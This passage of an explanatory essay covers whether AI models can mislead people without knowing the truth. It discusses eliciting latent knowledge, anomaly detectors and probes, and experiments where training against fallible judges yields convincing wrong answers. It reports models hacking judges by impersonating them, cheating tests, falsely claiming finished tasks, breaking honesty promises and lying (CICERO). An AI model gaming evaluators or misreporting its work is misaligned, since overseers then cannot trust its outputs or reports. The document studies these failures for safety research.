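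Christiano and colleagues don't present their list as necessary conditions, and they accept that people could still argue about whether the model "really knew" even if all of them were met. In 2021 they saw no need to settle this, because every method they considered failed even where the model obviously knew. This is a sensible way to choose research problems, but it means that a full solution, by their definition, might do nothing about errors the model doesn't recognise.

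### From accurate prediction to knowledge

The main reason to think the predictor knows about tampering is that its predictions are right. A thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, and the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal.

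The argument is persuasive when the thief's methods affect the picture in detail. Suppose the thief puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond. The footage then depends on what the film shows and on how quickly and at what angle the screen goes up. A predictor that gets the footage right across many such variations must have something inside it that varies with the screen. Christiano and colleagues similarly point out that faked scenes in general look normal only because someone worked to make them look normal.

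The argument is stronger because the AI searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good. Most ways of tampering with a camera produce a bad picture, so if the AI picks a plan that involves tampering, it is unlikely to have found that plan by luck. A predictor that can single out the rare successful ways probably represents what they do.

But the argument assumes that the hidden fact affects what the model has to predict, and that the model predicts correctly because of that effect. These assumptions can fail in several ways.

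**The predictor may also be fooled.** In one of the report's training methods, a person operates the vault, tries to trick other people, and then records what really happened. Christiano and colleagues note that the person may sometimes find a trick that fools even the predictor. The direct translator then gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it even though it correctly reported what the predictor believed.

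They argue that these cases are limited, because a predictor that correctly expected normal footage after the operator hacked the camera must have spotted the weakness that the operator used. They acknowledge leaving out some subtleties of the argument. One gap is that a predictor that misses both the theft and the hack will also expect normal footage, and it will be right, because successful tampering makes the picture match what an uninformed observer would expect. A correct prediction is therefore evidence that the predictor noticed the hack only if it would have noticed the theft.

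**The fact may not affect the training loss.** Suppose a dealer sometimes supplies a fake diamond that looks real in all footage, and nothing else the predictor observes depends on which stone it is. Distinguishing real stones from fakes would not lower the predictor's loss, so training does not favor learning the difference, even though the owner would care a great deal about it. The predictor also could not tell the stones apart, because its inputs are the same in both cases and so its internal state is too.

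**A model may use the same calculation for outcomes that are good and outcomes that only look good.** The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the risk of choosing actions whose predicted outcomes look good without being able to tell which outcomes are good. Arithmetic provides a small example of how this could happen.

Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime takes a number a that has no factor in common with n, and checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every prime passes. The number 561 also passes for every permitted choice of a, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. A program can predict the test's result perfectly by doing the same calculation for 561 as for 563, which is prime, and nothing in that calculation records which of the two is prime. Better tests exist, but the program can predict this one without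 using them.

Something similar could happen in a model with unfamiliar concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They note that someone could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals. Facts about individuals might therefore be derivable for such a model without being known.

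**The model may not predict consequences.** The SmartVault's AI plans by predicting what will happen. Developers can instead train a model by rewarding actions that turn out well, and it may then learn which actions to take in which situations without representing their results. Christiano and colleagues say their problem statement applies "almost verbatim" to such a model, as long as it has acquired some knowledge that helps it achieve a low loss.

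The problem statement carries over to this kind of model, but the argument from prediction does not, because it relies on accurate footage as evidence of knowledge and this kind of model produces no footage. If covering the camera earned reward during training, the model needs some way to recognise when to cover it. It can do that without tracking whether the diamond is there, so it can learn to mislead people without knowing the truth.

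The code reviewer is closer to this case than to the SmartVault. It has learned a lot about code by predicting text, so there is good reason to think it knows what an access check does. But when it approves a change, it does not predict what will happen on the company's servers, and nobody has checked such a prediction against the outcome. The argument therefore supports the claim that the reviewer knows some facts about the code, but not the claim that it knows whether a particular change will fail on a particular server.

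### Hazards that nobody understands

Christiano and colleagues describe a hidden harm that ELK would not reveal. In an appendix on how powerful AI might act on people's behalf, they imagine that people breathe a slightly different atmosphere with no obvious or immediate problem, but slowly "go off the rails". If the decline were slow enough, an outside observer could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

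They suggest handling this with caution. An AI can reason that people should, where possible, keep living in the conditions they have adapted to, even if it does not understand why a new atmosphere would harm them. They regard the hazard as a general challenge that humanity will face if technology changes the environment quickly, rather than a problem "with alignment per se".

There is a good case for limiting ELK to harms the AI knows about. An AI that does not know about a harm is not hiding it, and the remedies are better science and more caution, which people would need even without AI. But suppose an honest AI proposes the new atmosphere and, when people ask, says it is safe because it mistakenly believes so. They will suffer just as much as if it had lied, and ELK would not protect them even if it worked perfectly.

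### When honest answers are also true

Perhaps capable models will rarely be in this position, because they'll know nearly everything that matters. Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is true. They describe the environment with a causal model, which lists the variables and how they influence one another, and give the agent (the AI system) its own causal model, which may be wrong.

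An honest answer is the agent's best guess, meaning the y that makes P_A(Y = y | o) largest, where o is what the agent observes and P_A is probability in the agent's model rather than in the real environment. An agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure can therefore give the same honest answer. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models usually assert facts in conversation rather than list probabilities. Under this definition, even an agent that knows very little can always be honest.

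The first of the theorem's two conditions is that the agent must be *in a position to correctly guess* Y. This means that whatever the agent observes, one answer is the most likely in the real environment, and that answer is almost always true. The condition is more demanding than the word "guess" suggests. Friedl and colleagues show that it holds exactly when the observations settle the question, so that P*(Y = y | o) = 1 for the true answer y.

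The agent must also be capable enough. They measure capability by regret, δ, which is the expected reward the agent loses by not acting in the best possible way. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent with low regret across a wide range of changes to its environment must have an accurate causal model of it. From this, Friedl and colleagues derive a limit on the agent's errors. For small δ and some constant C,

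|P_A(Y = y | o) − P*(Y = y | o)| ≤ Cδ.

The true answer has a real probability of 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. Every other answer has a real probability of 0, so the agent gives it at most Cδ. Once the agent is capable enough that Cδ is below ½, the true answer is its best guess, so an answer is honest exactly when it is true.

The proof covers almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover an AI with unfamiliar concepts.

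The theorem separates the two kinds of flaw that the code reviewer doesn't know about. The files it read determine whether each of the 10 derivable flaws exists, so a sufficiently capable reviewer would find them. The 20 absent flaws depend on the server's settings, which the reviewer has not seen. Making the reviewer more capable would bring P_A closer to P*, but even P* does not determine whether these flaws exist.

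The condition also applies to everything the agent might observe. The files sometimes don't show whether a change has a serious flaw, so the reviewer is not in a position to correctly guess whether it does, and the theorem does not guarantee that the reviewer's honest answers to that question are true.

### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

Developers cannot reward honesty directly if they cannot see what a model believes, but rewarding true answers may have the same effect. In Friedl and colleagues' football example, the authorities check every decision after the match with an infallible video review and reward the referee for each correct call. His best policy is then to report honestly whatever he thinks most likely.

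Real evaluators make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn to predict the mistakes its evaluator makes during training, every fully capable agent will say what the evaluator is going to believe. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator.

An evaluator that makes no mistakes during training may still make them elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that do equally well in training, it may therefore still produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might label code as correct or incorrect and get every training example right. An agent trained on those labels may learn to say whether code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. These two behaviors differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to detect.

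This impossibility result leaves room for methods that look inside the agent or otherwise favour honest ones. It also concerns whether an agent reports what it already knows. In the proof, the agent that goes wrong has a correct model of the world and uses it to predict the evaluator. If researchers found a way round the result, they could extract that agent's knowledge, but they would learn nothing new from an agent that lacked it.

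### Why no reporter can separate identical states

The limit on ELK applies to any method that works from the model's internal state. Let s be the model's entire internal state when it answers. A reporter's answer, a probe's output and the model's own words are all calculated from s, so each can be written as r(s). If a flawed change and a sound one lead to the same s, then r(s) is the same for both, and any method that gives a yes-or-no answer gets one of them wrong.

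In practice, two different changes will never produce exactly the same state, because the model has read different code. What matters is whether the differences have anything to do with the flaw. Suppose that any given state is just as likely to arise from a flawed change as from a sound one. Then P(s | flaw) = P(s), and Bayes' rule gives

P(flaw | s) = P(s | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(s) = P(flaw).

Someone who could read the state perfectly would still have the same probability they started with. A detector that used the state to score changes would do no better than chance, however much data it was trained on.

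The reviewer's 20 absent flaws are like this. Looking inside the model leaves the probability of a flaw at about 2.0% among the 980 changes that either have an absent flaw or are sound.

The 10 derivable flaws are different because the reviewer has read files that together reveal each one. Its internal state probably contains enough of their content for some calculation to find the flaw. But a probe that performed this calculation would find the flaw even though the reviewer had not inferred it, so the probe's success would not show that the reviewer had a belief to report.

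Suppose a perfect ELK method makes the reviewer disclose everything it knows. The reviewer reports the 10 known flaws, and the company rejects those changes. Of the 990 that remain, 30 (3.0%) have serious flaws, down from 4.0% before. The company could ask for a probability instead of a verdict, but if the reviewer's state gave no sign of the remaining flaws, the reviewer could honestly say 3% for every change, and the company would not learn which 30 to reject.

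One security hole that a model deliberately conceals could do more harm than 30 honest errors combined, and elicitation would be valuable for that reason alone. But the company could not conclude that the remaining changes were safe just because the reviewer was honest.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ELK requires translating what the model knows into human terms. A less demanding approach is to check whether the model produced its output for the usual reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) explains how this might work in the vault.

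Researchers first collect cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce this appearance. For instance, the predictor may represent light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor expects a safe-looking diamond in a new case, the researchers check whether the same explanation holds. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the diamond still looks safe, but a stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains why. The researchers can flag this case without knowing what the thief did.

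Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where the model handles an input in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks unusual.

The approach could in principle help to tell ignorance from pretence. In one test problem that the Alignment Research Center suggests, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may think that the character doesn't know or would lie. The mechanisms that produce the wrong answer should differ between these cases, even though the words are the same.

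A model may have many normal reasons for the same output. The researchers estimate an upper limit, ε, on how often bad reasons such as tampering occur in the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases could be the full set of good ones. They treat a new case as suspicious if at least one such set fails to explain it. This rule is cautious, and can be too cautious. If there are a billion equally common good reasons and ε is one in a billion, each good reason is rare enough that it could be tampering.

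A more serious problem is that the diamond may appear safe for a new but good reason. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, the method may flag a clever defence that stops a thief, as well as tampering, because both are new reasons for the diamond to appear safe. The Alignment Research Center's tentative remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both readings look normal after a successful defence because the diamond is in place, whereas after tampering they look normal because someone has interfered with both. The researchers would check whether the two readings still agree because of the diamond.

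All this relies on a precise notion of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in large networks. The Alignment Research Center had neither in 2022 and has continued to work on both. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment.

Other researchers have tested simpler versions that use statistics of the model's activations instead of explanations. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors only when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could recover the correct answer from the models' activations even when the models gave the wrong one. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

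That score may overstate the detector's ability. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that every normal prompt in the original data contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by flagging prompts without that name. They replaced the two names with 16 names for each role. They trained detectors on easy questions with some of the normal names and tested them on hard questions with names not used in training.

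Most of the detection tasks became harder. When detectors could also learn from unlabelled test cases, the best method averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are small and now old. No detector worked well for every model and task.

Johnston and colleagues also compared questions where the two roles give different answers with questions where they agree. On Llama, the best method scored 0.77 when the answers differed and 0.81 when they were the same. On Mistral, the scores were 0.96 and 0.93. The detectors therefore identified the unusual role about as well when both roles gave the same answer. They were responding to how the model was answering, or perhaps to remaining traces of the names, and did not need to represent whether the answer was true.

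This is why mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need a translated belief, though it still needs something inside the model to differ. Some of the models never learned to answer differently for the two roles. Johnston and colleagues excluded those combinations of model and task from their results because they did not expect a detector to work without anomalous behaviour.

A good detector trained on approvals of sound changes would miss the code reviewer's honest errors for the same reason. It might flag an approval given despite a flaw the reviewer had noticed, because the reviewer reaches that approval by a different process from usual. But for the other 30 flawed changes, the reviewer read the code, found nothing wrong and said so, just as it did for the 960 sound ones.

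## How can a model mislead people without knowing the truth?

A model can make convincing errors without concealing anything, as the code reviewer did when it sincerely approved 30 flawed changes. Such errors arise when someone who can't see every flaw chooses which of a model's outputs to use, or which to train it on, because they remove only the errors they notice.

### Selection by a fallible evaluator

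Suppose a model writes 100 answers to hard technical questions, of which 5 are sound and convincing, 20 are flawed but just as convincing, and 75 are visibly bad. An evaluator that accepts every convincing answer will accept 25, and 20 of those (80%) will be flawed.

The evaluator raises the share of sound answers from 5% to 20%. It removes the errors that are easy to recognise, which were most of the original ones, but every error left among the accepted answers is one it cannot detect.

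Nothing in this process has to represent the flaws. The model wrote its answers without sorting them into good and bad, and the evaluator responded only to how convincing they were. The model may represent some of the flaws, but selection would give the same result if it represented none. If it represented none, a lie detector or an ELK method would have no hidden knowledge of the flaws to find.

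A sharper evaluator helps less than one might expect. If it catches half of the convincing flaws, it accepts 5 sound answers and 10 flawed ones, so 67% of what it accepts is still flawed. More generally, if there are s sound answers and q convincing flawed ones, and the evaluator catches a fraction c of the convincing flaws, then

flawed share of accepted answers = q(1 − c) / (s + q(1 − c)).

The evaluator would have to catch almost 99% of the convincing flaws to bring the share of accepted answers that are flawed down to 5%, because sound answers are so rare. If the model had written 50 sound answers and the same 20 convincing flawed ones, only 29% of the accepted answers would be flawed even if the evaluator caught none.

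Developers can also train the model on the evaluator's verdicts. Suppose each round of training triples the likelihood of each kind of convincing answer relative to the visibly bad kind. The model's output then changes as follows.

| Rounds of training | Sound and convincing | Flawed but convincing | Visibly bad | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
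| 2 | 15% | 60% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 18% | 72% | 10% | 90% |

The model seems to the developers to have improved enormously. It does give more sound answers, but their share can never exceed 20%, because training boosts convincing flawed answers by the same factor. If the evaluator slightly preferred the convincing flawed answers, perhaps because the sound ones admit more uncertainty, each round would make sound answers rarer relative to convincing flawed ones, and accuracy would eventually fall.

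If the evaluator that catches half of the convincing flaws misses the others at random, a flawed answer gets less reward on average than a sound one, and further training will favour sound answers. If it always misses the same kinds of flaw, the model can learn to produce only those kinds, and the share of flawed answers stays at 67%.

AI evaluators often make more errors by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. In 14 of the 20 settings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers.

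### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most popular way to refine a language model after its initial training on text. In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly.

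In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers used two reward models for this task, a general one based on chatbot users' preferences and one based on human judgements of similar arguments.

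In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests. In a pilot study, students had mostly tried two or three simple tests, so during training the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

Wen and colleagues compared models' outputs on 250 questions per task before and after RLHF. The models were hardly more correct after RLHF, but people approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes in judging them.

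| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

As a control, the researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

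The RLHF models had learned to make their errors harder to spot. In the reading task, they backed wrong answers with invented statistics and argued consistently, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In the programming task, they wrote tangled, incorrect programs that passed every test the students thought of. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and its error was easier to catch.

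Wen and colleagues then tested whether a detector built for intended deception would also work on unintended deception. They adapted a probe that other researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in its prompt. The probe detected the sleeper agent's bad behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model, even after a search for the best settings.

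We would expect that result if the RLHF model did not register its errors as errors. But probes can also miss beliefs a model holds, as Cooney and colleagues found with trained lies. The test therefore shows that probes that detect deliberately trained deception may not detect errors that arise by selection. It does not establish what the model knew.

### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The code also left the story out of the reward model's input. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the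 time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to be right, but may not explain all of the original result.

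Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited time and information.

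This criticism makes the study much weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give a model the text it is asked about. But it also makes the reading experiment a clearer example of a model learning to mislead without knowing the truth. For most of the training questions, the text the model was given didn't contain the answer, so the model could be right only by luck. The reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on those questions, so training could reward little besides persuasive writing.

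### Experiments with AI evaluators

Later experiments replace the human evaluators with AI judges. These experiments mostly use mathematics, because researchers can check the answers without showing the judge the answer key.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school maths problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the model as judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%. Only 20% were correct, compared with 21% at the start. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first.

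Let A be the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers that it rejects. Zhou's formula for the gap between how good the answers look and how good they are is

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − A) × F − A × M.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong. In Zhou's experiment, A barely moved while F rose from 0.65 to 0.91. When the model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only about 9 points. An evaluator's blind spots therefore matter most on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

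The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that weren't used in the training. Google's Gemma accepted 92% of them, up from 76%. Zhou also tried a panel of three models from different developers and passed an answer only if all three accepted it, but 55% of the wrong answers still passed.

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems when it works them out without seeing a proposed answer. It could therefore have derived most of the correct answers, but it did not do so when it wrote its quick answers, and usually did not when it judged those quick answers.

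Zhou got the same effect without training. A smaller model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and selected among them using its own verdicts. Compared with taking a single program, this selection widened the gap between acceptance and correctness from 20 to 59 percentage points, but raised the share of programs that worked only from 27% to 29%. The model's weights never changed, so it could not have learned from the judge's verdicts how to fool the judge.

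In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models in 12 pairings with different judges. No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average, but the judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With one small judge, OLMo-2 1B, acceptance reached 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of acceptance, the larger of the two models improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain.

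In one of the answers that a judge wrongly accepted, the model correctly works out that three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. This looks like an ordinary slip, and nothing in the answer suggests that the model had the right total and hid it.

Larger models can learn cruder tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments within its answers, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of them. With an even weaker judge, it wrote lines such as "The judge is convinced."

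*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports similar behaviour after long training, including the phrase "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

These models learned something about their judges. But a model can learn to write claims that convince a judge without knowing whether the solution is right, because those claims earn the same reward either way.

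Rewarding persuasion directly has a similar effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. One model, Qwen3-8B, became much more persuasive and made up more than twice as many claims as before. It may have known it was making some of them up, which would make those lies, but the reward didn't depend on whether it knew. Whether the rest count as deception is a separate question.

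### Confident safety assessments without scheming

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI safety research. One plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

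They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be confident and badly wrong. Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task lacks the clear success criteria of a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, though people may still be good at judging it. For instance, people can recognise a bus in a picture even though it is hard to define exactly what makes the picture show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgements of it are systematically wrong.

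Safety research has many such tasks because researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on model organisms, and judge how far the results apply to the model they care about. If an agent learns from human ratings of these judgements, it also learns the raters' systematic errors, which do not cancel out over many ratings as random errors tend to.

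Human researchers also make systematic errors. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to catch, including its sheer volume and the possibility that some of its arguments will be too difficult for people to follow. Two of their other reasons bear most directly on how a model can mislead without knowing the truth:

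- **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, more intensively than anything that shapes a human researcher's work. As in the worked example, this removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Alien mistakes.** Agents may make mistakes that people would not, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for.

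Physicists abandoned the aether because experiments eventually contradicted it. Errors in safety assessments may not be found in time, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model first. Even if each study is sound, combining many of them can produce an overconfident assessment when they share the same hidden assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on how models behave when a coding task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. A model that misrepresents its work in this way may well know that it hasn't done the task, so a lie detector could help in these cases.

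Bowkis and colleagues rely on reasoning rather than measurement for errors the agents don't know about. They suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects too recent to be in the agents' training data, and checking whether the agents reach the right results.

They see two ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but someone still has to find out whether it does. Developers could also break hard judgements into easier ones, but some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and someone has to combine them.

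### Would a capable model know that its work was bad?

One might doubt that an AI could be a capable researcher and still produce worthless work without noticing. A person who is paid by the word and expects no readers might write rubbish, but would know it was rubbish. Similarly, an AI that understands alignment as well as a human expert should notice a fatal gap in its own argument. If its arguments also appeal to the particular people reviewing them, it has presumably thought about what those people find convincing. On this view, a capable AI that produces bad work is in a sense pretending, and it holds a true belief about the work that a detector could find.

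The alignment researcher John Wentworth replies that nothing in training requires the model to represent the better answer. A very capable language model that has learned only to predict text writes research as good as an expert's when given the right prompt. Given another prompt, it writes poor research, because it is accurately predicting what a less competent author would write. It can do this without working out what the expert would have written. Further training would make it work that out only if doing so improved its predictions, increased its reward or made the model simpler.

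Wentworth's reply shows that a model can do bad work without being aware of it. It doesn't show that capable models are usually unaware, and his example partly supports the other side. If a different prompt would produce expert research, the model can at least derive the better answer, and researchers might get it by changing the prompt. They would be worse off with an agent that could not do the task well under any prompt.

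A model can also learn what reviewers like without learning what is true. For example, it could include many robustness checks because it has learned that reviewers trust papers with them, without having determined whether its conclusion is right.

A model probably needs a stable belief to deceive people strategically over many conversations, as the case for the strong hope in lie detection assumes. But selection can produce misleading work even if the model has no strategy. If an evaluator has the same blind spots every day, the errors it misses will be biased in the same direction every day. So a consistent pattern of errors in the model's favour isn't enough to show that it has a plan.

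### Learning what the evaluator will miss

Training might still teach a model which answers are flawed, even though selection doesn't require that knowledge. In the worked example, sound answers and convincing flawed ones earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to tell them apart. But if the evaluator catches some of the convincing flaws, a model that can predict which ones will be caught can fix only those, which takes less work than fixing them all. To do this, it may have to represent both the flaw and the evaluator's likely reaction. The model would then know about the flaw, and a detector could look for that knowledge.

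There is good evidence that models come to represent their graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were graded or overseen as its capabilities training went on. The increase appeared in games and in tests of capability and alignment.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such beliefs affect what a model does. The researchers took versions of o3 from early and late in this training, none of which had received safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy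 a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the late version had learned about the grader therefore affected its behaviour much more than it did for the early version.

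*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason made them exploit loopholes in their tasks 32% to 170% more often. The trained models also wrote more about such loopholes, but it is unclear whether they thought about them more or only began to write down thoughts they already had.

These results show that some models know what a grader rewards, but not that they know which of their own answers are wrong. Højmark and colleagues' method could help researchers test this if they gave copies of a model different beliefs about what its evaluator overlooks. If the errors moved to wherever the model thought nobody would look, it would probably be tracking the evaluator's blind spots. If the errors stayed the same regardless of these beliefs, they would more likely be left over from selection. Selection would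 also be the better explanation if the model relied on its own flawed results in later work where a mistake would reduce its reward.

A company could try this on its code reviewer by leading it to believe that engineers never recheck certain files. If the reviewer then approved more flawed changes in those files, it might be letting through flaws it had noticed. But it might instead have read those files less carefully. The flaws would then be derivable, but the reviewer would still have no knowledge of them to reveal.

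## Is it deception if the model does not know the truth?

Errors that survive selection can mislead people, but they are not deception under the traditional definition, which requires the deceiver to know or believe that what it conveys is false. Some researchers prefer definitions without that requirement, arguing that it is hard to establish what a model believes and that a false answer can do the same harm whether or not the model believed it. These researchers differ on what should replace belief, so the choice of definition affects what an overseer has to examine.

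### Deception as a pattern of false beliefs

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals, if it regularly misleads people in a way that its training or function explains, for example because it learned to win a game or please its users.

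One of Park and colleagues' examples of deception is CICERO, Meta's AI system for playing the board game *Diplomacy*. It went offline for ten minutes during a game, and when another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They also count repeating common misconceptions as deception, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. They don't count a chatbot's confabulations, which they see as inaccuracy rather than systematic manipulation.

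They chose this definition to help manage risk. They argue that what matters for that purpose is whether an AI system behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. The definition also applies on most views of AI minds. For instance, if language models only play roles, they can still learn to play deceptive ones.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, agrees that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular output. The definition covers a model that repeats a misconception only because its training made those words likely. It also covers a poker program that bluffs, even though the bluff, unlike the repeated misconception, works only if it misleads the other players.

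### How a firefly's signal misleads

Biologists had a similar problem with animals that mislead one another but probably have no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* mimic the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond. James Lloyd investigated this behaviour, and *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) uses it as a case study in deception.

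The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential definition of deception in his book *Signals* (2010). A signal is misleading if it moves the probabilities of states of the world in the wrong direction. It is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them while harming the receiver. The probabilities depend on how often senders use the signal in each state, so the definition applies even to bacteria.

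Suppose a male *Photinus* has a female of his own species nearby with probability 0.2, a *Photuris* predator with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.7. At first, only females of his own species give the mating flash, so a flash means that a mate is certainly there. Then a predator happens to produce the same flash, and the male responds as if the probability of a predator were 0. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* points out that the first such flash may be an accident, but the predator gets a meal and is more likely to reproduce, so the behaviour spreads.

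Suppose that eventually every predator flashes as reliably as a mate does. By Bayes' rule,

P(predator | flash) = 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 1/3.

| | Mate nearby | Predator nearby | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flash | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After the flash, first mimic | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After the flash, mimicry established | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

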